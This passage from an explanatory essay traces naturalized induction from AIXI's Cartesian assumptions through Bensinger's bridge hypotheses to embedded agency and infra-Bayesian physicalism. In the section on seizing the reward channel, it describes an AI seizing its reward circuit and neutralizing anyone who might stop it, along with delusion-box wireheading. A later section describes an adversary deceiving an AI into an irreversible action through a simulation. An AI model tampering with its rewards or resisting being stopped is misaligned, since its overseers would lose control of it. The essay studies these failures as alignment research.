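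The anonymous specialist was more optimistic and compared the training to raising a child. The specialist thought it might even be easier, because AIXI explores no more than is strictly rational, but accepted that keeping control for long periods could be very hard.

### Seizing the reward channel

AIXI's rewards are part of its percepts, so it cares only about what comes through its own input channel. Bensinger calls this preference solipsism. He describes an AIXItl that has one outward-facing camera and learns about its body from its shadow, reflections and the dents it leaves in walls. Eventually it discovers the circuit that registers its rewards. Controlling that circuit produces reward more reliably than doing what the programmers wanted, so AIXItl takes it over. In the dialogue, Bensinger adds that it would neutralize anyone who might try to stop it.

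Bensinger and the specialist both recognized that this is not a mistake by AIXI's own standard. V_V regarded it as a general problem with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximize a reward signal. Ring and Orseau's 2011 paper supports a similarly broad diagnosis. They considered four agents based on AIXI, each with access to a "delusion box" that lets it rewrite its inputs. They argued that three would use the box constantly and only the knowledge-seeking agent would not.

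Alex Mennen proposed a version of AIXI that values what happens inside the environment's program instead of its own percepts. It would still be Cartesian, but it would have no reward channel to seize. Bensinger accepted that some Cartesian agents don't seize their rewards and some non-Cartesian agents do. AIXI's tendency to seize its reward channel comes mainly from what it values, so it is weak evidence against the bridge axiom. Bensinger still worried that a Cartesian agent like Mennen's, if it wanted paperclips, might edit its camera feed to show more of them and believe that it had changed the world.

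### Damage and upgrades

The third symptom, non-self-improvement, is more closely tied to the bridge. AIXI can learn a lot about the computer in its robot, but it will treat that computer as equipment between itself and the world. It can't recognize that a faster processor would improve its thinking or that a damaged one would impair it, because its formula fixes in advance how it will think.

Xia proposes an inner sensor as a remedy. A scanner passes over AIXItl's transistors and sends it a 0 for each positive state and a 1 for each negative state, so that it can learn how its computations correspond to its hardware. Bensinger replies that AIXItl would only become good at predicting the scanner's output. It would still assume that its future actions will come from updating on its present memories, whatever happens to the cells that store them.

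A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* thought AIXI could get further than this. It might find a computer whose outputs always match its own, make a trivial change to test the connection, and improve the machine to earn more reward. Bensinger found this plausible but expected AIXI to be less careful with a computer it saw as a useful tool than with one it took to be itself. The commenter replied that AIXI would at least see that wrecking the computer would stop its outputs from affecting its inputs, which seems reason enough to be careful.

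The anonymous specialist argued that AIXI's hypotheses already cover most tampering. Suppose that after cycle 718 one action has the effect of another. AIXI will believe that it chose the first action but will see the wrong arm move. An environment with this change built in is still a computable program, and so is one that alters AIXI's sensors in a computable way.

This is a good answer for rewired arms and cameras, but it doesn't seem to cover damage to memory, which was one of Bensinger's main examples. If someone erases AIXI's last hour of percepts, the robot will then act as AIXI would with the shorter record. AIXI's choices aren't computable, so none of its programs can predict exactly what the robot will do. The specialist granted that AIXI can't understand uncomputable changes, but added that computable agents can't either.

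The specialist points out that a chip able to run AIXI would not need upgrades. AIXItl would need them, but a version with a larger limit on program length would be too big to appear among the original's hypotheses. Xia replies that a small program can still hold generalizations about a larger one, just as a brain can think about a galaxy.

Bensinger proposes a learner that looks for the simplest lawful universe in which its data would be likely to arise, and pairs it with simple bridge hypotheses. AIXI instead looks for the simplest program that would print the data. When Xia objects that nobody has shown mathematically that Bensinger's alternative works better, Bensinger calls this "a completely reasonable worry". AIXI's theorists have since worked on a more modest change, in which the agent predicts its own actions.

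### Agents that predict their own actions

Wyeth and Hutter study "joint AIXI", the most direct modification of this kind. Ordinary AIXI looks for programs that print its percepts when fed its actions, whereas joint AIXI looks for programs that print the whole record of actions and percepts. A program loses weight for badly predicting either the agent's actions or its percepts, so each action becomes evidence about what kind of world the agent is in.

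They test joint AIXI on an environment that echoes the agent's last action, like the copying Everett. They prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI never settles into predicting the echo. The probability it assigns to the whole run of correct echoes falls towards 0 as the run gets longer. This can't happen to ordinary AIXI, because its hypotheses always include the short echo program, whose weight sets a minimum for the probability of the run.

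The proof assumes that an adversary chooses the actions. AIXI's choices are harder to compute than anything in its hypothesis class, so Wyeth and Hutter could find few useful guarantees about them and considered the worst case instead. Joint AIXI might never choose such a damaging sequence of actions itself, and no one yet knows whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments.

Normalization fixes the problem for deterministic environments. Joint AIXI's probabilities, like those of ordinary AIXI, add up to less than 1 because the record might end. Normalization rescales the probabilities of the possible next symbols so that they add up to 1. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the agent's predictions then converge to the truth in every deterministic environment in the class, whatever actions it takes. They doubt that this holds in environments that involve chance, but the question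 is open. If the missing probability represents death, as Martin, Everitt and Hutter proposed, normalization restores learning by removing the agent's ability to expect its own death.

Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI, which MIRI researchers introduced in 2015. Its hypotheses are programs that can consult a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about what such programs will probably print. A program could query the oracle about its own output and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. The oracle avoids a contradiction by answering that query at random. Reflective AIXI is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so it can learn to predict its own behavior.

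They call this an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. A computer can also approximate a suitable oracle more and more closely, which suggests a practical way to approximate the agent. The approach's main weakness is that it still assumes unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, extend this work to agents that have to predict one another. They trace joint AIXI's trouble to its hypothesis class. Joint AIXI's policy is so hard to compute that, even in a computable environment, the resulting history may match none of its hypotheses. They therefore construct a class of "universes", each describing an agent and its environment together, and prove that the class can include universes containing agents that reason with that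 same class.

Their agents can also use their own choices as evidence about similar agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent playing against an exact copy of itself can expect the copy to make the same choice, so it has reason to cooperate.

Meulemans and colleagues set aside the possibility that the agent or its environment might modify the agent's policy, so the theory doesn't yet cover brain damage or upgrades. Their universes still generate the agent's actions and percepts in a format fixed in advance, which leaves Alice's bridge axiom in place. An earlier proposal by Orseau and Ring goes further, and in its most extreme form the agent is only a collection of bits on the environment's tape, which the environment can change or erase like any others. Wyeth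 and Hutter accept that this seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they think it makes too few assumptions to be a useful theory of intelligence.

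## How later work recast the problem: embedded agency and derived bridges

In his series, Bensinger gave MIRI the question of how to define a learner that is part of the world it learns about, and outlined an answer using bridge hypotheses. MIRI soon added the question to its research agenda, but later work took up bridge hypotheses less consistently.

### From blog posts to a research agenda

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out the technical problems MIRI wanted to work on. They ask what would correspond to Solomonoff induction for an agent inside its environment, call this "the question of naturalized induction", and cite Bensinger's opening post of December 2013.

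Soares and Fallenstein want a definition of the task before anyone looks for a practical algorithm, and they explain why with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the position on the board doesn't determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches a tree of possible moves. Nobody can build the full tree, but designers who understand it know what their programs are approximating. For naturalized induction, Soares and Fallenstein ask for the set of environments that contain the agent, a simplicity prior over that set, and a way to score the agent. Their statement of the problem keeps Bensinger's worry about priors but doesn't mention bridge hypotheses.

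*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares 2015) covers the same material in more detail. It was the fifth of six reports explaining the agenda, according to MIRI's *New report*. The paper does not cite Bensinger, but Soares recommends Bensinger's opening post as further reading in his LessWrong announcement of the same name (So8res 2015).

Soares starts from the score that Solomonoff induction is designed to maximize:

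score(A) = Σ 2^(−L(M)) × S(A, M), over all programs M

Here A is the agent, M is a possible environment, L(M) is its length in bits, and S(A, M) measures how well A predicts M's output. Every part of this becomes unclear when A is inside M. Almost no programs contain A, and nobody has a good definition of what it means for a program to contain, or "embed", an algorithm. The set of environments must also include the real world, whose physics may surprise today's scientists as much as it surprised Newton's successors. And it isn't obvious how to score an agent that builds new sensors or changes its surroundings to make them easier to predict.

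The puzzle about embedding is close to Bensinger's, but Soares poses it from outside the agent. Cai had to guess which tiles produced its data, while Soares's theorist has to say which processes in a program count as the agent. A good definition of embedding would specify what Cai was trying to guess.

Soares calls all this the induction problem. The interaction problem adds actions, and he illustrates it with the Heating Up game. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, or use a very large amount of computation to crack the box open and take all ten. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. The agent's reward therefore depends on how much it computes as well as on what it does.

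Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's standard measure of intelligence for agents like AIXI can't represent this game, because its environments receive only actions from the agent. A commenter on the announcement suggested giving the agent heat sensors and letting it learn the pattern. So8res replied that an agent with a high score on the measure might do well if someone added a heat channel, but that the score doesn't guarantee it. AIXItl would almost certainly fail, since it can't consider thinking less for a few steps. The example is narrower and cleaner than the anvil one. Nothing damages the agent, and its sensors may work perfectly, but its computation affects the world by a route that the framework leaves out.

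Something like a bridge returns when Soares discusses goals. Suppose designers want an agent to make as much diamond as possible, and they define diamond by how its carbon atoms are bonded. If the agent's best model of the world is quantum mechanical, something has to identify what counts as a carbon atom in that model. Soares calls this problem ontology identification. It resembles the type error Bensinger described between sense data and physics, but here the mismatch is between values and physics.

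### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) presents the problem through two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold every possible game in his head, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. Because she is smaller than that world, she can't store a complete model of it. She is also made of the same materials as the world, so she can alter or damage herself. Demski and Garrabrant use AIXI as their formal model of Alexei and want an equally clear theory of Emmy.

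They divide the work into four subproblems:

- **Decision theory:** how Emmy can compare actions when her choice is just another fact about the world.
- **Embedded world-models:** how she can model a world that is larger than she is and includes her.
- **Robust delegation:** how she can build successors, or become a smarter version of herself, without losing her goals.
- **Subsystem alignment:** how she can keep her own parts from working against her.

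"Embedded Agency," by Demski and Garrabrant, makes naturalized induction one of several topics under embedded world-models. It cites Bensinger on bridge hypotheses and describes an agent that separately represents what it knows by introspection, what the universe is like, and a "bridging hypothesis" that connects the two. Demski and Garrabrant question whether this is the right structure, and they don't imagine babies learning this way. They also mention Thomas Nagel's phrase "views from nowhere" for hypotheses that describe a world as if from outside it.

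The remark about babies is weak evidence, because Bensinger was asking what a good learner must represent, not how people develop. Nagel's worry is stronger, because an agent never sees the world from outside. It is fair to ask why its hypotheses should start from an outside view, though Demski and Garrabrant don't offer an alternative.

Their larger addition is to show that an agent can model itself correctly and still be unable to choose. Suppose Emmy can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. If she knows that she will take the $5, the probability that she takes the $10 is 0, so calculating the expected value of taking it requires dividing by 0. An agent that relies on proofs can do worse. It may prove "if I take the $10, I get nothing", take the $5 for that reason, and thereby make the statement true, since in logic a false condition implies anything. A perfect bridge from Emmy's decisions to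 her hand wouldn't help, because she could use it to predict what her hand will do, but not what would have happened if she had chosen differently.

Demski and Garrabrant call the problems in *Embedded Agency* "largely a refactoring" of those in Soares and Fallenstein's agenda. So the citations connect Bensinger's 2013 post to both works, though mostly only the question carries over.

### New complaints about bridge rules

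Infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP) is the most developed attempt at an answer. Kosoy, who had commented on Bensinger's posts in 2014, published it with Appel in late 2021. They criticize agents like AIXI, whose hypotheses must predict the agent's own observations and so need to include bridge rules.

The most basic complaint is that bridge rules take many bits to specify. The laws of physics may be short, but a rule that turns a quantum wavefunction into the values of camera pixels is long, probably longer than the laws themselves. A simplicity prior is supposed to reflect the fact that the world follows simple laws, yet an agent like AIXI can use those laws only as part of a complicated hypothesis, which the prior penalizes. The agent also starts out considering it about as plausible that it is a clump of dust in space as that it is a robot, because the two bridges are about equally hard to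 describe.

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* argues that extra bits can do much more harm to an agent that acts than to a Solomonoff predictor, for which a thousand extra bits may add only about a thousand bits' worth of mistakes. If the agent has to guess a password and learns only whether each guess was right, the time it needs grows exponentially with the password's length, so twenty unknown bits can take about a million attempts.

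The next complaint is that these agents give the observer a special place in nature. Suppose someone throws a towel over a robot's camera, turning every pixel black. "All pixels are black" is a short description of the robot's data, so the hypothesis "physics is normal until all pixels are black, and then a constant of nature doubles" is only slightly longer than normal physics. As with the clause about the anvil, nothing the robot sees before the event can change the hypothesis's weight relative to normal physics. Written in terms of particles, the same exception would have to specify one camera in the whole universe, which might take thousands of bits. Bensinger's learner is less vulnerable to this problem than AIXI, since its physical hypotheses don't mention pixels. But it could still put the exception in its bridge, as a rule that colors mean something different after a black frame.

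The last complaint is that the trade-off between physics and bridges creates a security problem. Kosoy and Appel imagine an AI called Kappa, and a superintelligence called Mu in another, hypothetical universe. Mu simulates Kappa's surroundings and presents the data in a way that is very easy to describe. If the bridge to this simulation is 500 bits shorter than the true one, and the rest of the hypothesis is at most as long, Kappa will favor the simulation by a factor of at least 2^500. Mu can then make the simulation depart from reality at a chosen moment, so that Kappa takes some irreversible action that Mu wants. This scenario is speculative and requires Kappa to work out what Mu wants in some detail, but it exploits a more ordinary weakness, which is that a false hypothesis can win because its bridge is short.

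### How the bridge transform works

IBP first changes hypotheses so that they cover physical states and the outputs of programs together. Each hypothesis restricts which pairs (y, x) can occur and with what probabilities, where y is a complete list of what every program outputs and x is a complete physical history. For example, if a calculator is working out a sum, the number on its screen in x has to match the output in y of the program that computes that sum. Each hypothesis may describe physics in its own terms, such as tennis balls, atoms or quantum fields.

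The bridge transform then determines which programs the physical world is running. Kosoy explained to Filan in a 2022 podcast interview, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, that the universe runs a program if physics would look different had the program's output been different.

The formal version adds a third item, α, which is the set of all the output lists that the physical facts leave open. If every list in α gives a program the same output, physics has settled that output, and the program counts as running. The transform allows a distribution over triples (y, α, x) if it passes two tests:

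1. In every triple that has some probability, y is in α.
2. Take any rule s that replaces output lists with other output lists. Replace each y with s(y), and delete any triple where s(y) is not in α. The original hypothesis must allow the pairs that remain. (Their probabilities may now add up to less than 1, which the theory permits.)

Changing what the programs output should not contradict the hypothesis, as long as the change is consistent with what physics has determined.

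In a small example, a single program outputs 0 or 1, and the hypothesis leaves its output completely uncertain. One lamp is lit exactly when the program outputs 1, and another is always off. The table changes the output to 0 in cases where it is 1.

| Lamp | Case to test | After changing 1 to 0 | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lit exactly on output 1 | Lit; both outputs open | Output 0 with the lamp lit, which the hypothesis rules out | No |
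| Lit exactly on output 1 | Lit; only output 1 open | Deleted | Yes |
| Always off | Off; both outputs open | Output 0 with the lamp off, which the hypothesis permits | Yes |
| Always off | Off; only output 1 open | Deleted | Yes |

The first lamp must be running the program. The second lamp need not be. For cases in between, Kosoy and Appel proved that the greatest possible probability that the program is not running is

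1 − d

where d is the total variation distance between the two physical predictions, a measure from 0 to 1 of how far two distributions differ. If a faulty lamp stays off on output 0 and lights up 70% of the time on output 1, d is 0.7, so the program is idle with a probability of at most 0.3.

The agent locates itself by applying the same test to its own program, which takes a history of observations and returns an action. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, it considers its program with "red room" as the input and imagines two possible outputs, "raise the left hand" and "raise the right hand". If the physical world differs between the two cases, the universe is running the agent on that input, so the hypothesis predicts a red room. The robot's arm takes the place of the lamp. The number of copies makes no difference, because the universe is running the program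 on that input whether one machine does so or eighty do.

The agent then chooses a policy, much as in UDT, and doesn't revise its hypotheses as data arrive. If nothing runs the agent's program under a hypothesis, that hypothesis doesn't affect the choice, because the choice would change nothing there. Kosoy and Appel depart from UDT by making the agent responsible only for actions that follow a real history, meaning one in which the universe also ran its program at every earlier step. Otherwise the agent would have to plan for copies that someone had started with false memories, and it could never trust its memory enough to learn.

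### Why ordinary probability will not do

In the lamp example, the hypothesis left the program's output "completely uncertain", meaning that it allows every probability from 0 to 100% for each output and doesn't rank them. This is known as Knightian uncertainty, and it differs from assigning each output a probability of 50%. In infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy and Appel's theory of learning with such sets of probabilities, agents choose the policy that does best in the worst case the set allows.

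Suppose a learner instead used a single probability and gave output 1 exactly 50%. The lamp is always off, so the program should count as idle, with both outputs open in every case. But the test lets us change every 0 to a 1. Output 1 then has a probability of 100%, while the hypothesis allows only 50%, so the test fails even though the lamp has nothing to do with the program. As Kosoy put it in a comment on *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, ordinary hypotheses imply that, "more or less, all programs are always running".

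The agent needs the same kind of uncertainty about its own future actions, or it can't meaningfully consider doing something else. Emmy has this problem with the $5 bill. Kosoy also argues that ordinary probability is unsuitable for an agent inside the world, because the agent is too small to hold a complete and true description of that world. A set of probabilities can be correct about some things and leave the rest unspecified.

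### The price in preferences

The theory's strangest consequence is that an agent can be certain that a program is running, but never that it isn't. In the last row of the lamp table, for example, the lamp is always off, yet the transform still allows the program to be running. Kosoy and Appel wanted this because a closer look at the lamp might reveal tiny details that do depend on the program, and a more detailed description of the world should only narrow down what the agent already thought possible.

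An agent that plans for the worst case can't usefully want a program not to run, because in the worst case the program runs whatever the agent does. Kosoy and Appel therefore require preferences to be monotonic, meaning that running more programs can never make the outcome worse, other things being equal. Kosoy's example is an agent that cares only about being in a red room and being in a green room. It must rank having both experiences at least as high as having either one, and rank having neither lowest, so it can't regard the red room as torture and prefer not to exist.

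For a selfish agent, death is then the worst possible outcome, and an extra copy of itself never makes things worse. For any agent, every world is at least as good as nothing. People don't have such preferences, and Kosoy later called this the strongest objection to the theory. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* suggests several responses, including that people are imperfect physicalists and that one should accept the odd conclusions. It also argues that the practical damage might be small, since an AI with these preferences would go wrong mainly when it had to choose between the end of everything and something people consider worse. This is not very reassuring, because the worst outcomes are among the cases that designers would most want a powerful AI to handle correctly.

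In April 2025 Ogren published a revision that removes the requirement. The original transform becomes the "liberal" one, and a new "conservative" transform keeps only the cases where physics settles as little as possible, plus those needed for consistency. For the lamp that is always off, the conservative transform drops the row in which only output 1 is open, so the program counts as not running. Agents can then prefer that a program not run, and the red room can be torture.

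Kosoy and Appel had considered nearly the same repair in 2021. They presented it as an easy way to avoid the monotonicity requirement, but expected it to interfere with learning. Under the conservative transform, unlike the liberal one, making a hypothesis more precise can add possibilities. For example, if a hypothesis leaves the program's output wholly open and unconnected to physics, the program is definitely not running. If the agent then becomes certain that the output is 1, the program counts as running, although nothing in the physical world has changed. Whether this harms learning is still unknown, because neither version has a developed theory of learning. The revision still looks worthwhile, since the monotonicity requirement was so hard to accept.

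### Whether the bridge is gone

According to *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, the theory's hypotheses "require no bridge rules". But Kosoy agreed when Filan described the agent's search for its own program as "the equivalent of bridge rules". Filan's description seems more accurate, because the theory computes a bridge instead of requiring the agent to guess one.

In the earlier example, a robot must touch a tile on its left or right, and its camera may be wired either way. On one hypothesis, when the tile is on the left, the arm's movement depends on what the robot's program does with input 0. On the other, it depends on what the program does with input 1. The transform derives "0 means left" from the first hypothesis and "1 means left" from the second. The robot never holds a separate belief about what 0 means, but it is still uncertain about the wiring, and its prior must include both possibilities.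 This removes Bensinger's artificial division between physical and bridging beliefs, and the joint hypothesis now includes the uncertainty that bridge hypotheses were meant to express.

A bridge rule was long because it had to pick out one machine from the whole universe. An IBP agent instead picks itself out with its own source code, which is also long but carries no complexity penalty. Kosoy and Appel come close to saying this when they compare IBP agents with Cartesian ones. A selfish IBP agent behaves like a Cartesian agent with a peculiar prior, and a description of that prior would have to include the agent's source code. The towel hypothesis becomes improbable for the same reason, since an exception for this one camera now adds roughly as many bits as the agent's program contains. Mu's simulations remain possible, but they lose their overwhelming advantage.

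IBP therefore depends heavily on the agent knowing its own source code. Quining gives a program access to its code, so this assumption is reasonable for software. But the agent is certain of its code, which makes the assumption the closest thing in IBP to a bridge axiom. If a fault changes the program without the agent noticing, the agent will search the universe for the program it used to be. Kosoy and Appel list uncertainty about the source code as future work. IBP also fixes the program's possible observations and actions in advance. Kosoy expects infra-Bayesian agents to handle self-improvement by reasoning about the successors they could build, an approach Yudkowsky had found less natural than letting an AI revise its bridge hypothesis.

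IBP also assumes that computations are all that matter. An agent that wants paperclips has to care about computations that simulate paperclips, and it can't distinguish a real paperclip from a simulated one. It is also not entirely clear that physics alone determines which computations are running. If a hypothesis takes a mathematical fact as known, the transform treats that fact as physically settled, so which computations count as running seems to depend partly on what the agent knows. Kosoy and Appel reply that an agent is physical, so once it has learned a fact, the world contains that fact in the agent's memory. They leave open whether this makes the answer fully objective.
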